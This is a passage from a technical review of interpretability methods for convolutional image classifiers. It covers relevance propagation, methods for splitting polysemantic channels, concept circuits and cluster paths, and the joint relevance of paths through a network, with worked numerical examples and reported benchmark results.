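In the zebrafish network, 112 of 352 channels passed. The researchers compared the DNA patterns behind these channels with a database of short sequences that regulatory proteins bind to. Many patterns matched proteins with known roles in the relevant cell type, although the network was given no information about such proteins in training. The researchers did this matching by inspection, which the error control doesn't cover.

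The researchers also built an artificial network to compare their statistical test with a simple ranking by relevance. Eight of the network's channels carried information about the target and eight carried none. The ranking couldn't distinguish the two groups. In one run, five of its top eight channels were uninformative. The statistical test kept the risk of a false finding close to the intended 5%.

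The ranking wasn't wrong as a trace of what the network does, however, because the network did use those uninformative channels. The test checks whether the channels a network uses are informative about the true answer. It could miss a watermark if the test photographs of safes carried the same watermarks as the training photographs, because the watermark channels would then be informative and could pass. The method relies on statistical association throughout, and the researchers didn't switch off channels or edit the DNA.

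### Automatic names for channels

Naming hundreds of channels by hand is slow, and two people may choose different names for the same channel. By 2025, researchers were using multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, to name channels from their reference images and to turn CRP's scores into written explanations. They judged the results only by reading examples for VGG-16. Fluent explanations could also make people more confident without making them more accurate, since confidence and accuracy were largely unrelated in the user study.

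*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) tests automatic neuron labels more strictly, by measuring how neurons respond to synthetic examples of the labelled concept. A neuron labelled "dog", for example, should respond to artificial pictures of dogs. The paper uses this test to compare its own labels with those of two other methods. The test checks what a neuron responds to, but not whether the network uses that neuron for a given class.

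Even a correct label may be too general to be useful. In one version of ResNet-50, the most common label was "dog", which the method gave to more than 146 of 2,048 neurons. ImageNet has over a hundred dog breeds, so these neurons may well have different functions, as the button channels did. A single label is too narrow for a polysemantic channel, such as channel 350 of features.26, which the network used for both cars and reptile scales.

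## 2022 to 2026: tracing units other than single channels

A composition graph treats each channel as one part, but the channels of a trained network don't match parts one to one. Channel 350 of features.26 mattered for both limousines and crocodiles, so a line to that channel could stand for bodywork or for scales. Conversely, several channels responded to the watermark lettering on the photograph of the safe, so no single node would represent it. Some remedies split a channel into several units, and others combine many channels into one unit. Only some of these methods still use relevance.

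### Splitting a channel by its inputs

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that a polysemantic channel has different inputs for each of its features. If a channel responds to both hairy dogs and mazes, lower channels for fur should drive it on the dogs and lower channels for lines should drive it on the mazes. The method has four steps:

1. Collect the 100 images that activate the channel most.
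2. For each image, run a backward pass from the channel's own activation to the layer below, which gives one score per lower channel.
3. Group the 100 lists of scores with k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres so that each list lies close to one of them.
4. Treat each cluster as a separate "virtual" neuron, and assign any new image to the one with the nearest centre.

The score in step 2 is the lower channel's activation times the derivative of the upper channel with respect to that activation, which is LRP-0 in a ReLU network. The pass covers only one layer, so relevance is unlikely to converge.

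Suppose a channel has the value 5 on both a dog and a maze. Lower channels for snouts, fur, lines and corners contribute 3, 2, 0 and 0 on the dog, and 0, 0, 2 and 3 on the maze. These contributions are far apart, so k-means would put the two images in different clusters. An ordinary composition graph of the dog photograph would already show the right inputs, since it uses only that photograph's contributions. PURE adds a matching set of reference images, so the graph no longer shows mazes next to the channel.

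Dreyer and colleagues applied this to the second-to-last layer of three residual networks trained on ImageNet. It separated lipstick from boars in one channel and printed letters from orcas in another. To measure purity, they cropped each top image to the region that activated the channel and passed the crop through CLIP, a model that represents similar pictures by nearby lists of numbers. They then compared two averages:

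within-cluster distance = average distance between two crops in the same cluster

between-cluster distance = average distance between two crops in different clusters

A good split has a small first value and a large second one. The baseline was an earlier method by O'Mahony and colleagues, which clusters the activations of the whole layer instead of relevance scores. PURE separated the crops better on all three networks, with any number of clusters from two to five. In ResNet-101, it came close to a grouping made directly from the crops with DINOv2, another image model. Dreyer and colleagues treat the DINOv2 grouping as an ideal visual separation.

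Activations do worse because they reflect everything in the photograph. For example, one channel responded to vegetation on the horizon, but its top images also contained aeroplanes or boats, and these unrelated objects made the layer's activations differ. The backward pass gives little weight to such objects.

However, CLIP is an imperfect measure of purity. One channel in ResNet-50 seemed to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP put the windmills and the dogs in separate groups because they look different, although the channel was probably detecting the same shape in both.

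PURE's assumption has a similar weakness, because a channel can encode a single feature that it detects through different inputs. The "animal on branch" channel might respond to birds through feathers and to monkeys through fur. PURE could split it in two even if every later layer used the channel in the same way for both animals. Its backward pass starts from the channel's activation, so the clusters contain no information about how later layers use the channel.

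### Building the split into the network

Virtual neurons exist only as cluster centres, so they cannot be switched off one at a time to test whether the network uses them. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) instead splits the channel itself, arguing that tools such as feature visualisation, which creates an image that activates a unit, are difficult or impossible to use on a unit outside the network.

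Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, do this without any labels. They cluster the contributions to a channel, much as PURE does, and then divide the channel's incoming weights among new subunits. If one cluster relies on an input clearly more than the others do, its subunit gets the whole weight. If a few clusters stand out together, they share the weight equally, and if none do, all the subunits share it. The method divides the bias too. For every input, the new weights add up to the old one:

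Σ over subunits of (weight from input i to the subunit) = original weight from input i

In the example, the dog subunit gets the weights from snouts and fur, and the maze subunit gets the weights from lines and corners. On the dog photograph, the dog subunit has a value of 5 and the maze subunit has a value of 0. The network adds the two values before applying ReLU, so splitting the channel doesn't change the network's output for any image. An experimenter can now set the dog subunit to zero and measure the class score, which was impossible with PURE.

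### Directions that separate relevance

A feature spread over many channels calls for a unit that combines them. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, treat the activations at one position as a point in a space with one axis per channel. They rotate the axes, so that each new axis is a direction that mixes channels, and then rotate them back. The two rotations cancel out, so this virtual layer doesn't change the network, but relevance can be measured between them. (Sparse autoencoders also learn directions that mix channels, but they reconstruct the activations only approximately.)

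A group of the new axes is called a subspace. Let a be the list of activations and c the list of relevances per unit of activation, so that c_j = R_j / a_j for active channels and 0 for the rest. If the columns of the matrix U_k are the axes of subspace k, its relevance is

R_k = (U_kᵀ a) · (U_kᵀ c)

For example, suppose two channels have activations of 3 and 1 and relevances of 3 and 1, so c is (1, 1). One new axis points along the sum of the two channels, (1, 1)/√2, and the other along their difference, (1, −1)/√2. The first has a relevance of (4/√2) × (2/√2) = 4 and the second has (2/√2) × 0 = 0. The total relevance is still 4, but it now lies along one direction instead of being split between two channels.

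Chormai and colleagues first looked for the directions with the highest average relevance for a class, a method called principal relevant component analysis. They tested it on features.21 of VGG-16, the last convolution of the fourth block. They kept only the relevance that passed through one direction, made a heatmap from it, and deleted 16×16-pixel patches in order of their relevance in the heatmap. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, averaged over 50 ImageNet classes, where lower is better.

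| Relevance kept | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| Most relevant direction | 5.36 |
| All channels (ordinary heatmap) | 5.97 |
| Most relevant single channel | 7.67 |
| Direction in which activations are largest | 7.92 |
| Random direction | 9.28 |

The gap between the best direction and the best channel is good evidence that VGG-16 spreads its evidence for a class over several channels. The best direction also outperformed the ordinary heatmap, probably because it leaves out negative relevance that hides weaker positive features.

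Their second method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides the whole layer into several subspaces at once. It chooses the rotation that maximises

objective = (average over subspaces k of √S_k)²

S_k = √(average over examples n of (R⁺_kn)²)

Here R⁺_kn is the relevance of subspace k on example n, with negative values set to zero. An example is one position in one photograph. The square in S_k favours subspaces that have high relevance on a few examples and little on the rest. The square root in the objective favours solutions in which every subspace has some of the relevance. The next table shows the effect for two examples with a relevance of 4 each.

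| Division | Subspace 1 | Subspace 2 | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example each | 4 and 0 | 0 and 4 | 2.83 |
| Both examples split evenly | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 2 |
| Everything in one subspace | 4 and 4 | 0 and 0 | 1 |

No formula gives the best rotation, so the method starts from a random one and improves it in small steps. Chormai and colleagues used 20 positions from each of 500 photographs per class and kept the best of three runs. With four subspaces for "basketball", the heatmaps highlighted the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

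They then repeated the deletion test, removing patches from all four heatmaps in parallel. DRSA scored 2.81 and random subspaces scored 4.07. A version that used activations in place of c scored 3.20, so relevance helped only moderately in VGG-16. In a newer network, NFNet-F0, both versions scored 1.96. The test gives better scores to heatmaps that cover different places, so it is of little use for judging features that share one place, such as the colour and shape of the flicker's eye.

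VGG-16 recognises "carton" partly by a watermark of Chinese characters, and one of the four subspaces for that class captured it. When Chormai and colleagues added such watermarks to a quarter of the photographs in four similar classes, including "safe", accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's above-average relevance from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer recovered 4.8 points but required watermarked examples. The subtraction changes the score without switching anything off inside the network, but it shows that the subspace captured much of what caused the errors.

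DRSA works on one layer at a time. It can show which pixels contributed to a subspace, but it doesn't link that subspace to parts in other hidden layers.

### Clusters linked by gradients

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, replace channels with clusters in every layer and link the clusters into a graph. They build one graph per class from 50 photographs:

1. Divide each photograph into regions with similar activations, starting at the top layer and subdividing the regions at each lower layer.
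2. Blank out everything outside a region, run the network on what remains and average each channel's activations.
3. Cluster these averages separately in each layer and drop the smallest clusters.
4. Calculate a weight for the link between each lower cluster and each upper one.

Each cluster's centre has a value for every channel. This addresses both problems, because one node can combine many channels and one channel can contribute to many nodes.

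To get a link's weight, Kowal and colleagues train a linear classifier to tell the lower cluster's regions from random images, which gives a direction for that cluster. For each region in the upper cluster, the gradient then shows whether a small step in this direction would bring the upper layer's activations closer to the upper cluster's centre:

link weight = (regions where the step brings them closer) / (all regions in the upper cluster)

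The weight is the fraction of regions where the effect has the right sign, whatever its size. A lower cluster with a tiny effect of the right sign on every region gets a weight of 1, while one with a large effect on only half of them gets 0.5, the value expected by chance. The weights are therefore not shares of relevance, and the links into a node don't divide up its activation. The method keeps only links that differ significantly from links made with random images.

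In VGG-16's graph for "tow truck", a cluster for wheels on the road had links from one cluster for wheels and another for asphalt. The last layer had two clusters, one for trucks and one for their surroundings. Kowal and colleagues tested the clusters by pushing activations away from a cluster's centre. This reduced accuracy on 50 classes faster than pushing them in a random direction, so the clusters capture something the network uses.

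The evidence for the links is weaker. Clusters with stronger average links up to the class also tended to produce higher class scores when the network saw only their regions. This correlation supports the link weights as a whole, but it doesn't test any one link, such as whether the wheel-on-road cluster depends on asphalt. The network also saw these regions as cut-outs on a blank background, unlike the photographs it was trained on. A graph of all layers takes about 36 hours to compute, compared with 15 minutes for four layers.

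### Circuits grown by switching channels off

*Granular Concept Circuits* describes a method that runs in the opposite direction, from lower layers to higher ones, and weights its links by ablation. It starts from the channels whose activation on a chosen photograph ranks in the top 1% across the dataset. It sets one of these channels to zero and measures how far each channel in the next layer falls:

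sensitivity of d to c = (fall in d when c is zero) / (sum of the falls in all channels of the layer)

Channels that rise count as zero. A link must have unusually high sensitivity and also pass a second test, which compares the images that activate the two channels most:

overlap = (top images that c and d share) / (top images of c)

The overlap must be above average for the layer. The method repeats both tests from each newly linked channel until no more links pass. Each starting channel produces its own circuit. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the method found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including ones for the sky, flags and a clock.

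The overlap test removes accidental links, but it probably also removes some real combinations of parts. A channel for horizontal wood may share few top images with an "animal on branch" channel that it helps activate. Chains that refine one feature pass the test more easily. In a circuit for a peacock, for example, broad blue tones led to blue scales and then to blue patterns on decorative objects.

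The table shows the average class score on 100 ImageNet photographs after the researchers set all the channels in each photograph's circuits to zero, and after they set the same number of other channels to zero instead.

| Channels set to zero | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| In the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
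| Chosen at random | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
| Outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

The circuits contain channels that matter. However, they start from unusually active channels, and the experiment did not test whether deleting the most active channels would have the same effect.

In a separate test on the last block of ResNet-50, the researchers removed links in order of strength. An earlier method by Rajaram and colleagues, which multiplies activations by gradients, produced slightly steeper curves. Its links resemble LRP-0 relevance and depend on the network's final decision, so the result mildly supports using relevance to find the links that affect a class.

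Growing circuits without a class is useful when the network makes a mistake. ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Switching off a circuit related to soccer balls raised the "schipperke" score, and so did doubling the activations in a circuit for features of the dog. These interventions link specific groups of channels to the error. In a survey of 33 people, 70% found the circuits more meaningful and varied than a Visual Concept Connectome, but this only measures how plausible the drawings look.

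### A decision as a sequence of clusters

*Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) groups the activations of many images into clusters in each of several layers, then describes a new image by its nearest cluster in each layer. With three layers, an image whose nearest clusters are 2, 5 and 1, in layer order, has the path 2→5→1. The method doesn't estimate how much one cluster contributed to the next. Later work gives clusters in different layers a joint relevance.

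To test how much of the decision a path captures, they trained a convolutional network to sort photographs of celebrities into five hair types, including "bald". They then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict the network's classification from the path alone.

| Information given to the random forest | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|
| Final layer only, 5 clusters | 71% |
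| Earlier layers only | 78% |
| Full path, 5 clusters in the final layer | 81% |
| Full path, 10 clusters in the final layer | 88% |
| Full path, 15 clusters in the final layer | About 90% |

The rise from 71% to 81% shows that the earlier clusters add information missing from five final clusters. That information may still be in the final layer itself, since the network computes its answer from that layer, and the later rows show that the clustering discarded much of it. Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe the paths as correlational, because a cluster can predict an answer without causing it.

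The researchers tested the method on a network with a known shortcut. In its training data, most cat pictures had a red patch and most dog pictures had a blue one. Randomising the patch colours lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 54%, which confirmed that the network relied on the patches. The paths reflected this reliance. Of the 4,578 images that followed one path, 4,576 had a blue patch. The researchers had to look at the images to recognise the patch, because each cluster describes a whole picture and doesn't mark any part of it.

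### The same bird in different drawings

| Method | Node | What links or weights the nodes | Does it propagate relevance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composition graph | Channel | Relevance passed between channels | Yes, from a class score |
| PURE | Part of a channel | Relevance of the channels below | Yes, from the channel's activation |
| DRSA | Group of directions in one layer | Relevance for the class, with no links between hidden layers | Yes, from a class score |
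| Visual Concept Connectome | Cluster of image regions | How often a gradient has the right sign | No |
| Granular Concept Circuits | Channel | Fall after ablation, plus shared top images | No |
| Cluster Paths | Cluster of whole images | Order of the layers only | No |

Nobody has run all of these methods on the bee-eater photograph, but their procedures suggest what each would show. The composition graph showed "animal on branch" with feathers and wood beneath it. PURE would keep that arrangement but might replace the upper channel with a narrower unit, such as "bird on branch", whose reference images show only birds. DRSA would give several heatmaps for the class "bee eater", perhaps one each for the head, the plumage and the branch, but would not show how the network built up any of these features.

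A Visual Concept Connectome would describe bee eaters in general. Its top layer would probably contain a bird and a background, with links from clusters for wings, leaves and branches. Granular Concept Circuits would give a set of separate chains, some of which might follow the sky or the leaves. Cluster Paths would give a few numbers and a page of photographs that share those numbers. Like the earlier explanatory graphs, all three could include parts that don't affect the "bee eater" score.

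The methods would therefore produce different drawings even if each worked perfectly. A disagreement between two methods shows that at least one is wrong only if both are meant to measure the same thing about the network.

### How the number of clusters shapes the parts

K-means returns as many clusters as the user requests, whether or not the channel has that many features. In ResNet-50, two clusters made a large difference for only a few hundred of the 2,048 channels that Dreyer and colleagues examined. Most of the others probably had one main feature, which PURE would still split in two. A few had three features, so two clusters still left some features mixed together.

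Purity scores offer limited help in choosing the number of clusters. The within-cluster distance generally fell as Dreyer and colleagues went from two clusters to five, but smaller groups tend to look more uniform. The between-cluster distance often fell too, which suggests that some of the extra clusters divided a single feature. Bağcı and colleagues avoid a fixed number by using HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves out ambiguous points. But it can only find features that appear in the images it is given, and images of a feature that activates the channel only moderately may not rank high enough to be included.

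DRSA has a different bias because its objective favours subspaces with balanced relevance. A class that depends almost entirely on one feature may still have that feature spread over four subspaces. Chormai and colleagues tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 subspaces, and in most cases DRSA separated the heatmaps better than the version based on activations. This supports using relevance at each setting, but it doesn't show how many strategies the network has.

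For the Visual Concept Connectome, Kowal and colleagues started with 25 clusters per layer and removed the small ones. The number left peaked at around 20 about a third of the way up the network and fell to about two in the last layer, usually the object and its background. They took this as a sign that early layers use more concepts. Part of the pattern may come from the method, because upper layers have fewer, larger regions and the threshold for removing a cluster depends on the number of regions. In the swimming trunks example, however, the most relevant channels in VGG-16's last convolution covered more than an object and a background.

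For Cluster Paths, the cost of finer clusters multiplies across layers:

possible paths = product over layers of (clusters in the layer)

With ten clusters in each of four layers, there are 10,000 possible paths, which is also the number of photographs that Kroeger and Bindschaedler used for the hair network. Such paths could predict the network's answers well, but each might group too few images to show what those images have in common. Real images follow far fewer paths than are possible. In a vision transformer with 800,000 possible paths, only 28,712 occurred, and the 1,000 most common covered 47% of the images.

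## 2022 to 2026: relevance of whole paths through the network

Relevance scores for single units don't show which units contributed together. In the worked graph, the inputs a1 = 1 and a2 = 2 feed the hidden neurons h1 and h2, and the output is h1 + 2 × h2 = 5. LRP-0 gives relevances of 5 and 0 to the inputs and 3 and 2 to the hidden neurons. Each score is the sum of the relevance carried by the paths through that unit. The four paths a1–h1, a2–h1, a1–h2 and a2–h2 carry 1, 2, 4 and −2. If they carried 3, 0, 2 and 0 instead, the four scores would not change, so only the path values distinguish the two cases.

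### Paths in graph neural networks

Researchers first scored such paths in graph neural networks, which take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and chemical bonds as edges. In each layer, every node updates its numbers using those of its neighbours, so information can travel three bonds in three layers. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* describes a version of LRP that scores each path. It passes relevance backward as usual but keeps only the relevance at one chosen node in each layer. The relevance that reaches the input is the path's score.

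The paper's experiments on film reviews show why combinations matter. A simple model that counted words separately treated "like" as positive in "didn't like". The graph network processed the words together and avoided this mistake. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example from chemistry. Its network predicted whether a molecule causes mutations, and an important sign was a group of nitrogen and oxygen atoms next to a carbon ring. Scores for single atoms had to credit each element separately, although the effect comes from the combination.

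The same method works on VGG-16 if each position in the image grid is a node. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* applies it to blocks 3, 4 and 5, recording only where a path enters and leaves each block. A block's three 3×3 convolutions together cover a 7×7 area, so one backward pass can trace positions spaced seven apart without mixing them up, and 49 passes cover the whole block.

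For a photograph of a teapot, relevant paths in block 3 followed local edges. In block 4 they converged on the handle, the spout and the knob, and in block 5 on the middle of the teapot. The researchers concluded that the network assembles the teapot from its parts. For a photograph of a dumbbell, the paths in blocks 3 and 4 were separate for the dumbbell and the arm holding it, but those in block 5 met near the wrist. This fits a known shortcut, in which networks recognise dumbbells partly by the arm.

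The drawings are weaker evidence that the block combines parts than they look. Each arrow points from a position at the bottom of the block to the average position at the top from which its relevance came. If most of the relevance at the top lies near the middle of the object, the arrows will point inward whether or not the block combines any parts.

Paths had a modest advantage over single positions in a numerical test. The researchers started from an empty 14×14 grid and added positions in the order expected to raise VGG-16's output fastest. They scored a set of positions by summing the relevance of all paths that stayed inside it. The average output was 14.04 with path relevance, 13.18 with LRP scores for single positions, 9.46 with gradient times input for single positions and 7.90 with a random order. The choice of rule therefore mattered more in this test than the move from single positions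 to paths.

### A product of shares

The relevance of a path is the output's relevance multiplied by the share passed on at each step:

relevance of a–h–output = (share of h's relevance passed to a) × (share of the output's relevance passed to h) × (relevance of the output)

With LRP-0, h2 receives 2/5 of the output's relevance of 5. It passes twice its own relevance to a1, so the path a1–h2 has a relevance of 2 × 2/5 × 5 = 4. It passes −1 times its own relevance to a2, so the path a2–h2 has a relevance of −1 × 2/5 × 5 = −2.

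In 2022, Xiong and colleagues noticed that this product has the same form as a probability. If a particle starts at the class score and moves down one layer at a time, and each share is the probability of stepping to a particular neuron, then the probability of a whole route is the product of the probabilities of its steps. This process is a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current position. LRP's shares can be negative or greater than 1, so they are not true probabilities, but the same methods for adding up products still work.

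The normalised relevance measure, which Xiong and colleagues introduced in 2026, turns this analogy into a set of definitions. It scales the relevances of all paths to add up to 1, so the LRP-0 paths become 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and −0.4. Two further quantities follow:

joint relevance of several neurons = Σ of the relevances of all paths that pass through every one of them

conditional relevance of a given h = joint relevance of a and h / relevance of h

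A chosen unit can also be a set of neurons, such as a channel, in which case a path may pass through any neuron in it.

Negative relevance breaks some rules of probability. Two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone, but the joint relevance of a1 and h2 is 0.8 while the relevance of h2 is only 0.4, so the conditional relevance of a1 given h2 is 2. The relevance of a2 is 0, but its joint relevance with h1 is 0.4. The measure sets a conditional relevance to 0 when its denominator is 0, so multiplying the conditional relevance of h1 given a2 by the relevance of a2 gives 0 instead of 0.4. Path products avoid this problem because they use only shares passed downward.

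These definitions identify what the earlier methods compute. Before scaling, the values in the worked graph with LRP-0 are as follows.

| Method | Paths it adds up | Worked graph |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LRP heatmap | From one pixel to the class score | a1: 1 + 4 = 5 |
| Channel relevance | Through one channel to the class score | h2: 4 − 2 = 2 |
| CRP heatmap | From one pixel through a chosen channel to the class score | a1 through h2: 4 |
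| Edge in a composition graph | Through a lower and an upper channel to the class score | Needs a second hidden layer |
| Heatmap for a pair of channels | From one pixel through both channels to the class score | Needs a second hidden layer |

CRP's "conditional" heatmap is a joint relevance in this terminology, and dividing it by the channel's relevance would make it conditional. Apart from scaling, the joint relevance of two channels in neighbouring layers is the same as the edge between them in a composition graph. The new measure also covers layers that aren't neighbours and more than two layers at once.

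Joint relevance usually shrinks as more layers are included, just as a joint probability does, so three channels can score lower than a pair without being less important. Xiong and colleagues also tried an additive version, which gives a set of neurons a share of the relevance of every path that passes through at least one of them. On an example image, heatmaps from this version barely changed when they chose different neurons, probably because paths that passed through only some of the set contributed too much.

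### Adding up paths without listing them

A network has too many paths to score one by one. Message passing avoids this by rearranging the sum. Suppose a network has inputs a, a lower hidden layer g and an upper hidden layer h. The relevance of one input is

Σ over g, Σ over h of share(g to a) × share(h to g) × R_h = Σ over g of share(g to a) × [Σ over h of share(h to g) × R_h]

The expression in square brackets is the relevance of neuron g. It is the same for every input, so it only has to be calculated once. With 100 neurons in each of the three layers, there are a million paths, but the rearranged sum takes only two rounds of 10,000 multiplications.

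This is the ordinary backward pass of LRP, so LRP had been adding up all the paths since 2015. Limiting the sums in the chosen layers to the chosen neurons gives their joint relevance and has the same effect as CRP's masks. The pass can stop at the lowest chosen layer because the shares below it add up to 1.

Xiong and colleagues measured how much time message passing saves on a graph neural network. With three layers, adding up the paths inside a group of five nodes one at a time took about 0.2 seconds, while message passing took 4 milliseconds. With seven layers, the times were 142 seconds and 10 milliseconds.

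Skip connections need an extra step because some paths bypass layers. Xiong and colleagues insert copies of the skipped neurons that pass their values on unchanged, so every path has one neuron per layer. These copies are used only in the calculation and don't change the network's output. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) later simplified the bookkeeping for complicated networks by defining relevance within separate modules and multiplying the conditional relevances of successive modules.

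### Testing a path by ablation

Removing one neuron interrupts every path through it, so a single ablation can't test a single path. Xiong and colleagues compare four outputs instead. For two neurons or channels c and d, the joint contribution is

C = f − f(without c) − f(without d) + f(without both)

where f is the class score. An equivalent way to read this is as the effect of c with d present, minus the effect of c with d removed. For three layers, the formula uses all eight combinations of removals, subtracting the outputs with an odd number of layers affected.

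In the worked graph, f is 5 and removal means setting a neuron to zero.

| Path | Output without the input | Without the hidden neuron | Without both | Joint contribution | LRP-0 | z-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1–h1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a2–h1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a1–h2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| a2–h2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Each rule gets three of the four paths right. LRP-0's value for a1–h2 is too high because it counts a drop of 2 in h2 when a1 is removed, but ReLU limits the drop to 1. Z-plus leaves out a2's negative effect on h2. The joint contributions add up to 3, so no rule that conserves the full 5 could match all four.

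Xiong and colleagues score a whole explanation by calculating the Pearson correlation between relevance and joint contribution across many combinations of neurons. A correlation of 1 means that relevance rises in a straight line with joint contribution. For the four paths above, the correlation is 0.93 for LRP-0 and 0.97 for z-plus, even though z-plus hides the only negative path. An explanation can therefore score highly and still contain an important error.

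Adding the separate LRP-0 scores of each pair gives a correlation of only 0.54. The pair a1–h1 ranks first with 5 + 3 = 8, although its joint contribution is just 1. A sum of separate scores can't show that a1 matters mainly through h2.

### The strongest path and the greedy path

The greedy search that builds a composition graph selects the most relevant upper channels before it examines their inputs. In the worked graph with LRP-0, it would select h1, whose relevance is 3, over h2, whose relevance is 2. It would then follow h1 to a2, a path with a relevance of 2, and miss a1–h2, which has a relevance of 4.

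A greedy search can miss the strongest pair even when no relevance is negative. Suppose an upper channel A has a relevance of 6, divided equally among three lower channels, and another upper channel B has a relevance of 4 that comes from a single lower channel. The greedy search follows A and finds a pair with a relevance of 2, missing the pair through B with a relevance of 4. Keeping the top two channels at each step, as in the bee-eater graph, would find the stronger pair here, but not if there were a second channel like A. Xiong and colleagues note that greedy searches often miss the pair with the highest joint relevance.

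For two neighbouring layers of VGG-16, the remedy is to score all 512 × 512 = 262,144 pairs. A separate short backward pass for each upper channel gives its joint relevance with every lower channel. Longer paths need a cleverer search, which Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) describe in *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*. It resembles message passing, but each neuron keeps only its strongest route from the output instead of the sum of all routes:

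1. Working down from the output, multiply the absolute size of each share by the strength of the best route to the neuron above, and keep the largest product.
2. At the input, choose the neuron with the largest value and read off its route.
3. To find the next-best path, divide the remaining paths into groups according to where they first depart from the best one, and search each group.
4. Repeat, discarding paths with negative relevance, until there are enough positive ones.

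In the worked graph, the strongest route to a1 runs through h2 and has a strength of 4, while both routes to a2 have a strength of 2. The search therefore returns a1–h2. The search needs absolute values because two negative shares multiply to a positive one, so a route that has a negative product halfway down could still be the best.

This search is exact for single neurons but not for channels. The relevance of a path through channels is a sum over many neuron paths, and the channel path with the largest sum may not contain the neuron path with the highest relevance. For groups of neurons such as channels, Xiong and colleagues use an approximation that treats all neurons in a group as if they divided their relevance in the same way. On graph networks, this approximation found most of the true top paths when γ was at least 0.2, but it did poorly with LRP-0.

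The similarity between neurons that makes this approximation accurate also makes relevance less specific to the class. A rule that makes strong channel paths easy to find may therefore distinguish poorly between classes.

The researchers tested the approximate search on simulated epidemics among 1,000 people, in which a network predicted who would be infected. The five most relevant paths included the true chain of infection in about 94% of cases. Finding the best path took 0.14 seconds, while scoring every path would have taken more than 100 billion seconds. The researchers suggested using the method to break down the channels of image classifiers, but their experiments used only graph networks.

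### Channel pairs and clusters in VGG-16

Xiong and colleagues looked for the strongest pair of channels in layers 26 and 28 of VGG-16, the last two convolutions, on photographs of a bird, whales and a tench. They used the same composite as the bee-eater trace, with z-plus in the convolutions. For each photograph, they showed reference images for the top pair and a heatmap of the pixels whose paths ran through both channels. The heatmaps highlighted the bird's head or eye, the whales' fins and the body of the tench.

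These heatmaps are more specific than the ordinary ones shown beside them, but that comparison doesn't show what the pair adds beyond a single channel. A CRP heatmap for the upper channel alone might have marked the same head or fins. The tench result doesn't conflict with the people detectors that Summit found for that class, because a pair that is strong on one photograph may be unimportant across the class.

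The researchers also grouped neurons by position. Earlier work had found that many channels in VGG-16 are highly correlated, so tracing single channels can split one feature across several nearly identical paths. They used k-means to sort the positions in each layer into eight clusters based on the channel activations at each position. They then calculated the joint relevance of each cluster at the end of block 1 with each cluster at the end of block 5.

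In a photograph of two goldfish, the most relevant pair covered the upper fish's body, the third covered the lower fish's body, and the fifth covered the upper fish's tail and fins. The second and fourth covered the background. For the tench, the two most relevant pairs covered the fish, and the next three covered grass and the edge of a net. Ordinary heatmaps don't separate regions this way.

However, this separation may show where relevance went more than how the network built its features. Relevance passes through eleven convolutions between the two layers under the z-plus rule, so the method may separate the upper and lower fish only because they are in different places. The high rank of the background pairs is also based only on relevance. Replacing the background and measuring the "goldfish" score would show whether the network depends on the background.

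### Agreement with the interventions

The table shows the correlation between each method's scores and joint contribution. In addition to VGG-16, Xiong and colleagues tested a small, fully connected network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. This network has hidden layers of 256 and 128 neurons and classifies 97.71% of test images correctly. The MNIST results are averaged over the whole test set, and the VGG-16 results over 100 random ImageNet photographs.

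| Method | MNIST, pairs | MNIST, triples | VGG-16, channel pairs | VGG-16, cluster pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.947 | 0.447 | 0.528 | 0.399 |
| Sum of separate LRP scores | 0.457 | 0.010 | 0.0005 | 0.332 |
| Fall in output when both are removed | 0.196 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.344 |
| Sum of activations | 0.151 | 0.006 | 0.0005 | 0.162 |

Joint relevance had the highest correlation in every column. It also did better than the other methods when the researchers ranked combinations by each method and added up the joint contributions of the highest-ranked ones.

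The high correlation for MNIST pairs is close to a mathematical necessity. In that test, c is a neuron in the first hidden layer and d is one in the second. The class score is a weighted sum of the second layer, so

joint contribution of c and d = (weight from d to the class) × (fall in d when c is removed)

If d stays active, the fall equals the contribution of c to d. The product then equals the path's LRP-0 relevance, apart from the effect of biases. The two can differ substantially only if removing c switches d on or off, which removing one neuron among 256 rarely does. The result confirms that the method works as intended in a shallow network, but is little evidence that it does so in deep ones.

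The triples add an input pixel, which raises the number of combinations from 32,768 to about 25.7 million. Each path then carries very little relevance, so a neuron that switches on or off during an ablation can change the result more than the path itself does. This probably explains much of the fall to 0.447 and suggests that scores for long paths in VGG-16 would be less reliable than those for pairs.

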